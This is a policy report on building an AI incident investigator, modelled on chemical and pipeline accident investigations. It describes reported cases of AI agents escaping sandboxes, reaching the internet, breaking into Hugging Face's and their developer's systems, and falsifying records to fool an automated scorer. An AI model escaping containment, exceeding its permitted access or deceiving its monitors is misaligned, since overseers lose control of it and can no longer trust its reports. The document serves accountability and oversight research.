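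The board released some findings and recommendations before its investigation ended. In August 2005 it urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries, and the panel eventually found serious process safety problems at all of them. In October, the board urged the industry to keep occupied trailers away from hazardous equipment. It also presented six main safety issues at a public meeting in Texas City that month, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005).

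The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the board planned to complete 53 investigations between fiscal years 2007 and 2012 but completed 31. The auditors saw signs that it had completed seven more but could not confirm most of them. The board met its targets in the first two years, then fell increasingly behind, finishing only two of a planned eight in 2012. Six investigations had been open for more than three years. The board had put two fatal cases on hold to investigate the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, although it had already identified safety deficiencies in both that it could have addressed. One of the cases concerned a worker's death in 2008 at the same Texas City refinery.

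Managers blamed a shortage of resources and the need to keep moving investigators to new accidents. This is plausible, since the agency had about 20 investigative staff and lost 15% of them in an average year. But the auditors also found problems that money alone would not have fixed. The board had never defined a timely investigation, and its teams sometimes worked for months before learning whether they were writing a full report or a shorter case study. In three of the six cases the auditors sampled, 28% of the documents lacked identification numbers.

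The backlog was a lasting problem. In a later review, the inspector general told the board to recruit faster and prepare for staff departures, and board members agreed there was "much work to be done," according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. The agency's budget is still small, at $14 million in fiscal 2026, and the White House wants to close it, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026).

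The CSB investigates only a small share of the accidents that Congress described. Companies reported 495 serious incidents to it in the roughly five years to April 2025, or nearly 100 a year, but since 1998 it has sent teams to an average of about seven a year. The inspector general had pointed out this gap in fiscal 2016, according to *Chemical Safety Board Must Conduct More Investigations*. In 2025 the board published two volumes of incident reports covering 51 accidents, which is a sensible way to share some information about accidents it will never fully investigate.

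The CSB is too small to employ every specialist it needs. At Texas City it brought in outside experts on blast damage, vapor clouds, distillation and human factors, and it coordinated with OSHA, the EPA, the Texas environmental regulator and BP's own investigators. These arrangements and the use of outside laboratories let a small staff investigate a very large refinery, but they leave the agency dependent on other people's schedules and cooperation.

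### Applying this to AI

The Texas City investigation is a good model for examining the events that METR's agreement left out. An investigator working like the CSB would study months of earlier test runs to learn whether OpenAI's staff had come to see the kind of behavior that preceded the attack as normal. It would ask what managers measured and rewarded, and interview many more people than METR's team did. It would be free to look for neglect like BP's, though it might find none. AI developers could also make BP's mistake about injury rates, for example by treating a fall in harmful chatbot answers as evidence that their sandboxes are secure.

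The CSB's powers of entry would work poorly for AI incidents because they apply to property where a chemical release "has occurred." An AI agent might run on rented servers in one state and damage a victim's systems in another, while the company keeps the relevant records in a third. A law for AI would have to give investigators access to records and systems wherever they are, without requiring them to determine first where the incident occurred.

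A wrecked refinery unit also stays in place, so the CSB's investigators could remove the drum's alarm and find a hole in its corroded float. But OpenAI replaced its package library within days. If a company does not save the old system first, investigators may have nothing left to examine. An AI investigator would have to secure the evidence itself or order the company to do it, because firefighters and state inspectors would not already be at the scene.

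In other respects, digital evidence is easier to work with. Investigators, the company and people suing it can each have an exact copy, so one party's test need not spoil the evidence for the others. The CSB had to use computer models to estimate how the vapor cloud spread, whereas someone investigating an AI incident could rerun the AI system itself. Chemical laboratories can test a valve without having a stake in the refinery, but a neutral place to run a frontier model would be harder to find because many of the best-equipped organizations are the developer's competitors.

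The investigator would also need much better security than the CSB has, because model weights would be far more tempting to thieves than most of what the CSB collects. The EPA Office of Inspector General rated the CSB's information security program at level 2 on a federal scale where level 4 counts as effective, and the CSB's chief information officer post had been vacant since June 2025.

Finally, AI changes a lot in the two years a full investigation can take. The stack at Texas City was a 1950s design, and refineries still had others like it when the CSB published its report, but OpenAI had deactivated its research model before METR arrived. An AI investigator would need to publish urgent findings within weeks and leave the full history for later. The CSB also published urgent findings on the trailers before its full report, though this took months.

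## How are pipeline accidents investigated?

The NTSB, which investigates pipeline accidents, borrows engineers from the companies involved, including the one that may be at fault. The CSB hires outside experts when its own staff lack a specialty. Borrowing engineers from the companies has sometimes caused trouble, but it is worth considering for AI because many of the people who understand a frontier developer's systems work for that developer.

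### The NTSB and the pipeline regulator

Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, *General authority* (2017), the NTSB must investigate, or have someone else investigate, any pipeline accident that involves "a fatality, substantial property damage, or significant injury to the environment." Neither the statute nor the board's regulations defined the last two terms when the NTSB (2023) asked the public whether it should define them. For property damage, it was considering the dollar thresholds that the pipeline regulator uses for accident reports. For environmental harm, it proposed a spill of at least 1,000 barrels into navigable waters or other sensitive places.

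The vague wording leaves the board a lot of discretion, and Pipeline & Gas Journal (2017) warned companies that the board's choices are hard to predict. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* also lists required pipeline investigations that the board did not complete.

The regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), is part of the Department of Transportation. It writes the federal safety rules for pipelines, can order a company to fix a dangerous one, and conducts its own accident investigations. It also certifies state agencies to oversee pipelines within a single state. The NTSB investigates accidents too. It determines the probable cause, which is its formal conclusion about why the accident happened, and recommends changes. It does not write safety rules, order repairs or oversee state agencies.

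Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), when several federal agencies investigate the same accident, the NTSB's investigation has priority, with an exception for suspected crimes. The NTSB has first access to wreckage and witnesses, and it alone decides how and when to test the evidence. The other agencies can continue their own inquiries and exchange facts with the NTSB, but they have no part in determining the probable cause.

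### How the party system works

The NTSB calls the organizations that help it investigate "parties." The investigator in charge decides which ones to admit and names them at the first meeting near the site. An organization qualifies only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply people with useful technical knowledge. After a gas explosion, the parties might include the pipeline company, the maker of a failed valve and the state regulator. No organization has a right to join, except the aviation regulator in air accidents. Where practicable, a party must not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident. The NTSB almost never lets parties send outside consultants, because it wants people who know the company's own equipment.

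Each representative then signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, promising to follow the NTSB's directions and withhold nothing relevant. They also certify that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. If the company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings, including any that it considers legally privileged. Lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages cannot take part. Executives are generally excluded unless the investigation needs their technical knowledge.

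The NTSB divides the representatives into groups, each of which examines one aspect of the accident under an NTSB investigator. The members write up the facts together in field notes, which everyone signs before leaving the site. A member who disagrees signs anyway and writes the objection into the notes. Representatives may pass information to colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem, but they may not discuss the investigation publicly without permission.

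The head of each group then writes a factual report, and the parties check it for errors. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. But each can file a written submission proposing its own findings, cause and recommendations, which the NTSB puts in a public file along with the factual reports. The board members then debate and vote in a public meeting, during which the parties cannot interact with them.

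### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates around 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it cannot keep an expert on every kind of pipe and valve. A company's engineers can explain the equipment on the first day. They can also warn colleagues who operate the same equipment elsewhere, long before the final report is published.

The drawback is that the company sees the evidence early. Its representatives sign a form promising not to use the investigation to prepare for litigation, but also acknowledging that the facts may end up in court. Pipeline & Gas Journal reminded companies that the NTSB's factual record is what they "will be dealing with in all other matters." An engineer could protect an employer without lying, by not mentioning a file that nobody has asked for. People hurt in the accident cannot take part in the same way if their representative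 is pursuing their claims.

Something similar happened after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996. Boeing was a party to the investigation and told the NTSB it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory that vapor in a fuel tank had ignited. It later emerged that Boeing had studied the problem in military versions of the 747.

The NTSB then commissioned RAND, a research organization, to review its aviation investigations. In its 2000 report, RAND called the party system a key component of the NTSB's work and accepted that parties had information investigators could not get elsewhere. But it concluded that the parties' conflicts of interest could, in some cases, threaten the integrity of an investigation. It recommended that the NTSB rely less on the parties and more on independent experts from universities, NASA, the Defense Department and government laboratories.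 As of 2014 the NTSB had not adopted this advice, and according to its current description of the party system, updated in March 2025, companies still supply the expertise.

RAND's criticism is persuasive. Excluding the parties from the analysis limits their influence over the conclusions, but it does little about facts that never reach the investigators. Independent experts would help because they would have a better idea of what to ask for.

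### The San Bruno explosion

At 6:11 p.m. on September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline ruptured under a residential street in San Bruno, California. The explosion threw a 28-foot section of pipe about 100 feet. The fire killed eight people, injured many more and destroyed 38 homes. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) owned the pipeline and had relocated this part of it in 1956. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traces the rupture to a badly welded seam from that project. The flaw would have been visible at the time, and it grew until a rise in pressure broke the pipe.

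The pressure rose because of electrical work at a PG&E terminal that afternoon. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company's president, describes how little PG&E had planned for this work. The company's approval form for the job had nothing under "Sequence of Operations," and a technician had to phone the control room that afternoon to ask how the valves would behave. When the power failed and valves opened, the workers at the terminal didn't know until the control room told them three minutes later.

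PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:11 p.m. | The pipe ruptures and the gas ignites |
| 6:18 | PG&E's dispatch center learns of the explosion |
| 6:23 | Dispatchers send one service representative to assess the scene |
| 6:35 | Two mechanics report to a company yard on their own initiative |
| 6:54 | Police tell the dispatch center that they need the gas shut off |
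| 7:06 | The mechanics leave the yard to close the valves |
| 7:29 | The control room closes valves at another station remotely |
| 7:30 | The mechanics close the valve south of the break by hand |
| 7:46 | The mechanics close the valve north of the break by hand |

One control room operator told investigators afterward that he had known within seven minutes which pipeline had broken. The NTSB also had a record of that evening's phone calls. At 6:55, he told the dispatchers that this pipeline was feeding the fire, while another operator and a superintendent were agreeing that the break was in a smaller local line. Nobody was in charge of putting the information together. If investigators had relied on the interview, they might have concluded that the control room understood the situation quickly and was merely slow to act.

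### PG&E's inaccurate records

For decades, PG&E's records wrongly listed the broken section as seamless pipe, and the company initially told the NTSB the same thing. But the pipe had visibly split along a welded seam, and no manufacturer made seamless pipe of that size in 1956, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

PG&E used the records to decide how much pressure the pipe could take. PHMSA's *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA* notes that the company considered 400 pounds per square inch the maximum, and that the pressure at the rupture stayed below this. An investigator with only the company's paperwork would have concluded that the pipe was sound and operating within its limit.

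The NTSB acted on this before issuing its final report. On January 3, 2011, less than four months after the explosion, it urged PG&E to search for drawings, test results and other records for its pipelines in populated areas, including records that other firms held. It wanted PG&E to use "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records to calculate a safe pressure based on the weakest part of each pipeline. If PG&E could not find good enough records, the NTSB wanted it to test the pipes under high pressure instead.

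The most useful lesson of San Bruno for AI is probably that investigators need to examine an operator's records critically, because a company can hand over everything it has in good faith and still mislead them. They need to know who made a record, what it was based on and whether anything outside the company confirms it. At San Bruno, investigators could check the records against the pipe itself. After an AI incident there may be no equivalent object, so they need to check a developer's statements about which version of a model was running, or how a sandbox was configured, against other evidence. If a developer cannot document how a sandbox was set up, investigators can adapt the NTSB's fallback by rebuilding the sandbox and testing whether an agent can get out.

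### Findings against the regulators

The NTSB also criticized PG&E's regulators. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, said they had "placed a blind trust in the companies" they oversaw. Both the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, and the federal Department of Transportation had exempted older pipelines from pressure tests. A test would probably have exposed the bad weld, so the NTSB named the exemptions as a contributing cause. It also named the commission's failure to notice the weaknesses in PG&E's safety program, and it found that PHMSA lacked good measures of whether state regulators were doing their jobs.

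According to the CPUC's *NTSB Investigation to Date*, the state commission's investigators reached San Bruno on the evening of the explosion, a day before the NTSB, and helped with the investigation from then on. ISHN reported during the investigation that experts from PG&E and PHMSA also worked on the examination that found welded pipe where the records showed seamless pipe. So three parties helped to establish facts that later counted against them. This is encouraging, but a broken pipe is hard to dispute, and the case is weaker evidence that parties will help to establish facts that only they know.

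The board adopted its report within a year of the explosion. In it, the board connected the accident to two earlier ones it had investigated, from 1981 and 2008. PG&E had been slow to send qualified people to both, and the 1981 accident had also involved inaccurate records. A permanent investigator can recognize a pattern like this much more easily than a team assembled for one incident.

### The West Reading explosion

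A more recent investigation took twice as long. On March 24, 2023, natural gas exploded in the basement of the R.M. Palmer candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killing seven employees and injuring ten people. The NTSB's *UGI Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Explosion and Fire* (2025) traces the gas to a plastic fitting that the gas company, UGI, had installed in 1982 and retired in 2021. UGI had capped the fitting but left it connected to the gas main at full pressure, which was common practice. Palmer's old steam pipe, about two feet away, had corroded and cracked, and the escaping steam heated the ground until the fitting failed.

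Nobody had measured the ground temperature before the explosion, so the NTSB relied on indirect evidence. A plastic insert from the same year, in a fitting much farther from the steam pipe, had not deteriorated in the same way. Computer simulations indicated that an intact steam pipe would have warmed the ground only modestly. A truck driver who made daily deliveries remembered sometimes seeing steam rise from a patch of pavement that UGI had replaced in 2021. The NTSB acknowledged in its report that it had not determined what ignited the gas or exactly what made the steam pipe crack.

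UGI's records were also a problem here. The company had documented an inspection of a shutoff valve in March 2021. When it dug up the street in July 2024 at the NTSB's request, it found the valve under the pavement, where it had apparently been since before that inspection. UGI suggested that its inspectors might have checked a nearby water valve with a gas cover on it instead. The NTSB found nothing to contradict this but could not confirm it.

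The worst dispute over evidence was with a regulator, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which was a party to the investigation. In June 2023, the NTSB asked it for five years of inspection reports on UGI's safety program. The commission refused, citing a state law that protected security information from "members of the public", which it decided included the NTSB. In September, the NTSB (2023) removed the commission as a party and issued a subpoena, a legal order that a court can enforce. After a legal fight, the NTSB received the reports in April 2024, more than nine months after it had identified the need for them.

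Removing a party is therefore a limited punishment. The commission lost its access to the investigation, but removing it did not get investigators the reports. A party system needs legal powers behind it, and those powers can be slow even when one public agency uses them against another.

The board scheduled its vote for December 10, 2024, and the final report is dated March 18, 2025, almost two years after the explosion. The state commission was also investigating, and its prosecutors later accused UGI of breaking state and federal rules in the Pennsylvania PUC's *Formal Complaint* (2026). The NTSB was able to explain the accident before anyone had settled whether UGI had broken the law.

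### A party system for AI incidents

If the proposed investigator had existed in July 2026, it could have admitted OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal Labs as parties. OpenAI's engineers could have explained how the package library worked and helped investigators read the transcripts. Hugging Face's engineers could have shown what reached their systems and when, and the two companies could have matched their records in the same group. METR and OpenAI differ on how many working credentials the agents found on July 10. Under the NTSB's rules, the parties would have had to agree on a number or put their disagreement in writing.

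Under the pipeline process, OpenAI would have had less influence over the conclusions than it had when it commented on METR's drafts. As a party, it would have checked the factual report and then put any other objections in a public submission. Hugging Face could have done the same, and readers could have compared both submissions with the investigator's conclusions.

Some of the NTSB's practices would need to change for AI incidents. At San Bruno, investigators secured the broken pipe soon after they arrived, so PG&E's engineers could not have altered it after learning what the investigators were looking for. An AI developer's engineers might still be able to change or delete logs. An investigator of AI incidents should therefore have its own copies of the important evidence before it shares any findings with the parties.

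Company representatives who had no part in the incident may also be hard to find, since the people who understand a sandbox best may be those who built it and ran the tests. The investigator should interview those people as witnesses and ask the company to send someone else to represent it, even if that person takes longer to answer questions. Hugging Face would need similar limits because it might sue OpenAI. Its engineers could join the investigation, but its lawyers could not.

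Rival developers are the hardest case. Under the NTSB's rules, they would not qualify as parties unless their own systems or staff had played a part in the incident. Yet engineers at Anthropic or Google could judge better than almost anyone whether OpenAI's explanation of its model's behavior was plausible. They would also have a commercial interest in OpenAI's methods and a stake in the result, since a harsh report might embarrass a competitor or lead to rules that applied to them too. The NTSB can share one party's confidential information with the others during an investigation, and a developer would have good reason to resist that if the information described how it trains its models.

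It would be safer to borrow individual specialists from rival companies for narrow questions, such as whether a sandbox had the usual protections, without showing them the weights or training methods. For broader questions, the investigator could follow RAND's advice and use experts from universities and government laboratories. These experts would have fewer conflicts of interest but less experience training and running frontier models, so the investigator would still need some experts of its own.

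## What should trigger an investigation if the company denies the incident?

Nobody could have hidden the explosions at Texas City and San Bruno, so investigators only had to work out why they happened. A containment failure, however, may leave no trace outside the developer's own computers, and the developer can miss it too. Even a victim may not have all the facts. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Mission Local describes a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The incident became public only when Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later.

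An investigator that waits for news reports will therefore miss many incidents. It needs a law that requires developers to report containment failures, and a way to investigate claims that a developer denies.

### How chemical and pipeline investigators hear about accidents

Federal rules require a pipeline operator to call the National Response Center, a government hotline for spills and accidents, within an hour of "confirmed discovery" and to update its report within 48 hours. Discovery is confirmed once the operator can reasonably tell, even from a preliminary evaluation, that a reportable event has occurred. Reportable events include deaths, injuries that require a hospital stay, costly damage, large gas leaks and anything else the operator considers significant. Operators must also report some dangerous conditions before they cause an accident, such as corrosion that has left a pipe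 too thin for its permitted pressure. They usually have five working days after confirming the problem.

The CSB operated for 22 years without its own reporting rule, although the 1990 law that created it required one. After opening in 1998, it relied mainly on news reports and the National Response Center to learn of incidents. It asked for public comments on a possible rule in 2009 but did not issue one. The environmental group Air Alliance Houston and others sued, and in February 2019 a federal court gave the board a year to comply. The board first proposed a four-hour reporting deadline, then extended it to eight hours in the final rule of February 2020. Companies must report a release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. A company that has already called the National Response Center only has to send the CSB the reference number from that call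 within 30 minutes.

The board could manage without a reporting rule for so long because explosions make the news. Without such a rule, an AI investigator would have very little information about incidents. Congress should therefore write the reporting duty and its deadline into the law that creates the investigator, so that developers have to report even if the new body is slow to write its own rules.

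### Harm or loss of control

Deciding what developers should have to report is harder. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) divides incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A law could require reports only after someone has been harmed, or whenever a developer loses control of a system, even if no one is harmed.

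A harm trigger is easier to apply, because people can usually agree that somebody died or that a company lost data. It also keeps the number of reports small. But the harm an escaped agent does depends partly on luck. One agent may reach the internet and find nothing useful, while the next takes the same route and finds a stranger's password. Investigators would learn about the weakness in the sandbox only after the second escape, even though both agents exploited it.

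A trigger based on loss of control would catch the first agent. The main objection is that it is vague and could produce many trivial reports, since agents run in enormous numbers and often try unexpected things. It could also discourage developers from monitoring their agents, because a company that looks carefully will find more escapes than one that doesn't. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts depend on how often people report problems and how widely they use a system, as well as how often it does harm. An investigator should not rank companies by the number of reports they file or open a full investigation into every report.

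On balance, the loss-of-control trigger is better, provided the law defines it tightly. Most laws now in force use something closer to the harm trigger.

### What the AI laws require

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York has since passed its RAISE Act. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives introduced two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

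California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident," as a California State Assembly committee analysis sets out:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

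The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. New York's definition is largely the same.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four categories, but unauthorized access to weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

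The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies that sign it two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, so the code seems to cover somewhat more than the Act's list of harms.

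| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Internal testing | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Covered, with an exception for tests designed to provoke deception | Only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much as in California | Much as in California |
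| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | Disputed for models not yet on the market | Not on their own |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Covered, with the same exception | Loss of control, unauthorized access to weights and some deception |

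Both California's law and the federal bill also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to law enforcement under the bill and to any appropriate authority under California's law.

### An escape that harms no one

On July 20, a day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model. KQED reported that this model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Suppose the post did no harm.

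In California, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident as a loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. The law would have required a report only if the model had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The result would probably be the same under New York's law. In Europe, the incident would fall outside the EU AI Act's list of harms, and a regulator would also have to decide whether the Act covered an unreleased model.

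The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that would probably require a report. But the bill does not define "loss of control," and a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off at any time. The OpenAI staff on call in June, who advised that the test could continue, might sincerely have said the same. Clearly defining "loss of control" would be a good place to start. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

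The Hugging Face attack shows that whether California's law covers an incident can depend heavily on who applies the definition, and when. The law's exception for tests applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law excludes this kind of test. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, so someone could argue that the deception category applied, but it is debatable whether the tampering showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

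On August 10, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR's team found the falsified records during its third visit, which began five days after the hearing. No outsider had found them before then, so the official could not have considered them, but may still have been right. At the same hearing, the chair of the responsible committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

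OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents that got onto the internet in May through OpenAI's own package library, because the only controls they had bypassed by then were OpenAI's.

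### A duty to report harmless escapes

A better rule would require a report whenever an agent gains access to a system, account or network that its developer had not authorized for that run, or defeats the monitoring meant to confine it. The rule would cover internal tests and apply even if nobody was harmed.

Companies should have to report a model's behavior during a test only if it goes beyond what the test deliberately invited. KQED describes an April test in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed-off system and get in touch. The model did so, then also found a route to the wider internet. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to report the route to the internet but not the escape that the researcher invited.

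To keep the number of reports manageable, developers could have 72 hours to report an agent that got outside the company's network, took administrator control of a system or deceived its monitors, and could list lesser escapes every three months. California's large developers already send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use on roughly that schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. As with pipelines, the 72 hours should start when staff have good reason to think an escape has happened, even if they are still investigating. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet access around May 26, so under this rule the investigator would have heard about it around the end of May, about six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face.

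Developers might be more candid with a body that cannot fine them. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems, while agencies without regulatory powers can earn more trust. They also note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. A single hotline, like the National Response Center, could pass each report to both the investigator and the regulator, so the investigator would not depend on a regulator to tell it about an incident.

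### Claims from outside the company

A reporting duty does not help if the developer denies that anything happened. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both let members of the public report incidents, but the agency must review developers' reports and only "may" review the others, as the text of California's law on Counsel Stack shows. An engineer or a victim could send in good evidence and never learn whether anyone had read it.

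Evidence from other industries suggests that reports from outsiders are worth reading. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which medical staff were the best source of new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also helped identify some. They also cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7%. Outsiders could be even more useful for AI, because the developer may have a reason to keep quiet.

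The proposed investigator should accept petitions from a developer's current and former staff and contractors, from victims, and from outside researchers. Staff would need protection from retaliation. A petitioner should have to describe what happened, roughly when, and how they know, but not prove it or identify the developer. For example, Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI on July 16, but the investigator could have sent details of the intrusion to every frontier developer that day and asked each to search its records. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until July 20, so this might have saved a few days, during which the agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's systems.

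### A short preliminary inquiry

Within a day of a petition passing a basic check, the investigator should order the developer to preserve the relevant records, because routine deletion could otherwise destroy them. This order should not require much evidence, since preserving records is fairly cheap and discloses nothing.

The investigator could then take two weeks to decide whether the claim deserved a full investigation. During that time it could put written questions to the developer, require a senior employee to sign the answers, and demand a narrow set of logs from the period in question. It could also ask the victim or a cloud computing company for matching records. It should not be able to demand the model's weights or conduct a general search of the company's files.

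If the company denies the incident, it should have to explain how it searched. Even a willing company can miss something, as Anthropic did in its first search. A signed statement that the company found nothing is much more useful if it says which records the staff searched, what they searched for, and which records no longer exist.

Two weeks may be too short to settle a complicated dispute. METR's team waited longer than that for a reasonably full set of transcripts from a cooperative company. But the preliminary inquiry only has to establish whether there is enough to investigate.

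### How much suspicion is enough

The investigator should open a full investigation when specific facts would lead a competent engineer to think a containment failure may well have happened. An unexplained connection from a developer's test network to a victim's server would be enough, but a rumor that a laboratory has "lost control" of its newest model would not. Requiring proof that an incident probably happened would protect companies from unnecessary disruption, but that standard would often be impossible to meet because the developer holds most of the evidence.

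Gaps in the evidence should also be grounds for an investigation, such as when the developer cannot explain why its logs for the relevant night are missing. Missing logs do not prove that an agent escaped, but a company should not be able to avoid an investigation by keeping poor records.

The investigator would also have to consider how serious the incident was, since it could not fully investigate every credible claim. It should give priority to incidents in which an agent reached other people's systems, deceived its monitors or repeated an earlier escape, and to cases in which the developer's account conflicts with physical or digital evidence from other sources.

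Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that investigations should "open only upon clear triggers and be bound to the incident." They also suggest giving one agency priority so that a company does not face several investigations of the same incident. These limits are sensible because an investigator with a vague mandate could use a small escape as an excuse to search through a company's research. But the scope should follow the causes of the incident instead of fixed dates. The dates in METR's agreement, for example, left out the warnings in May. An investigator should be able to trace the same weakness back to its first appearance and find out how staff responded, while leaving unrelated models and projects alone. It should publish the scope at the start and explain any later extension.

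### False claims and rejected ones

A rival could use a petition to embarrass the company or tie up its engineers. A disgruntled employee might exaggerate, and anyone can ask a chatbot to write a convincing fake transcript. The investigator should therefore open a full investigation based on a transcript only if other evidence supports it, such as a network record or a witness with direct knowledge.

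Petitioners should have to declare whether they work for a competitor, are suing the developer or stand to profit from a fall in its share price. The investigator should not reject a claim because of such an interest, since a competitor's security team may be the first to notice an escaped agent. But it should look for independent evidence, withhold the developer's answers from the petitioner, and keep the claim confidential until it opens a full investigation. The petition form should include a warning that lying to a federal agency is a crime.

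If the investigator turns down a petition, it should publish a short explanation, for example that the records contradicted the claim, that there was too little evidence, or that the claim was credible but other cases were more urgent. The explanation should be clear enough that a company cannot present the last reason as a finding that nothing happened. It should leave out the developer's name unless the allegation is already public, and the petitioner should be able to ask the investigator to reconsider if new evidence turns up.

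## What can an investigator compel a company to hand over?

A company under investigation may still refuse to hand over evidence. In the United States, investigators usually obtain it with an administrative subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify that an agency can issue without asking a judge first. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has this power, and it can also require written answers from anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major cyberattacks, could not issue subpoenas and had to rely on companies' cooperation.

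### How a subpoena works

A subpoena typically contains a numbered list of requests and a deadline. The company's lawyers object to any requests they consider irrelevant, too broad or beyond the agency's authority, and the two sides negotiate. For example, the company might offer two years of records instead of ten.

If the agency and the company cannot agree, the agency must petition a federal court, because it cannot enforce its own order. The company can usually keep the disputed documents until a judge rules. If it then disobeys the ruling, the judge can hold it in contempt.

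*United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (Reavley, 2014), an appeals court opinion, set out three conditions: the subpoena must be within the agency's legal authority, the information must be reasonably relevant, and the demand must not be unreasonably broad or burdensome. The judge does not consider whether the investigation is a good idea. The government only has to make a "minimal" initial case, which the company must then rebut. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, the agency also needs a legitimate purpose and must not already have the information.

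Relevance is especially easy to show. The Ninth Circuit explained in *United States v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019) that it covers virtually any material that "might cast light on" the matter under investigation. A company that resists will therefore probably lose eventually, but it may withhold the documents for years.

### Transocean and the floating rig

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board served five subpoenas on the rig's owner, Transocean, in 2010 and 2011, according to the board's *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (2014). The subpoenas demanded answers to questions and company records, including documents from Transocean's own investigation. Transocean did not fully comply because it maintained that the board had no authority over the accident.

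The CSB can investigate releases into the air from a "stationary source," which the law defines to include structures, equipment and installations. Transocean argued that the rig was a vessel and was always moving, since it used thrusters to hold its position above the well. The appeals court replied that the thrusters were there to keep the rig largely stationary. The rig had been at the site for about two months and was connected to the wellhead by 5,000 feet of pipe.

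Transocean also cited a provision that bars the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate." It argued that the comma meant the NTSB had authority over all marine oil spills. The court decided that the provision excluded only the spills that the NTSB could investigate, and that this was not one of them because the rig had not been transporting anything. In any case, the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion, not the oil spill that followed.

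The court ruled for the CSB by two votes to one. Judge Jones dissented, arguing that a vessel is no more a stationary source than a hovering helicopter is.

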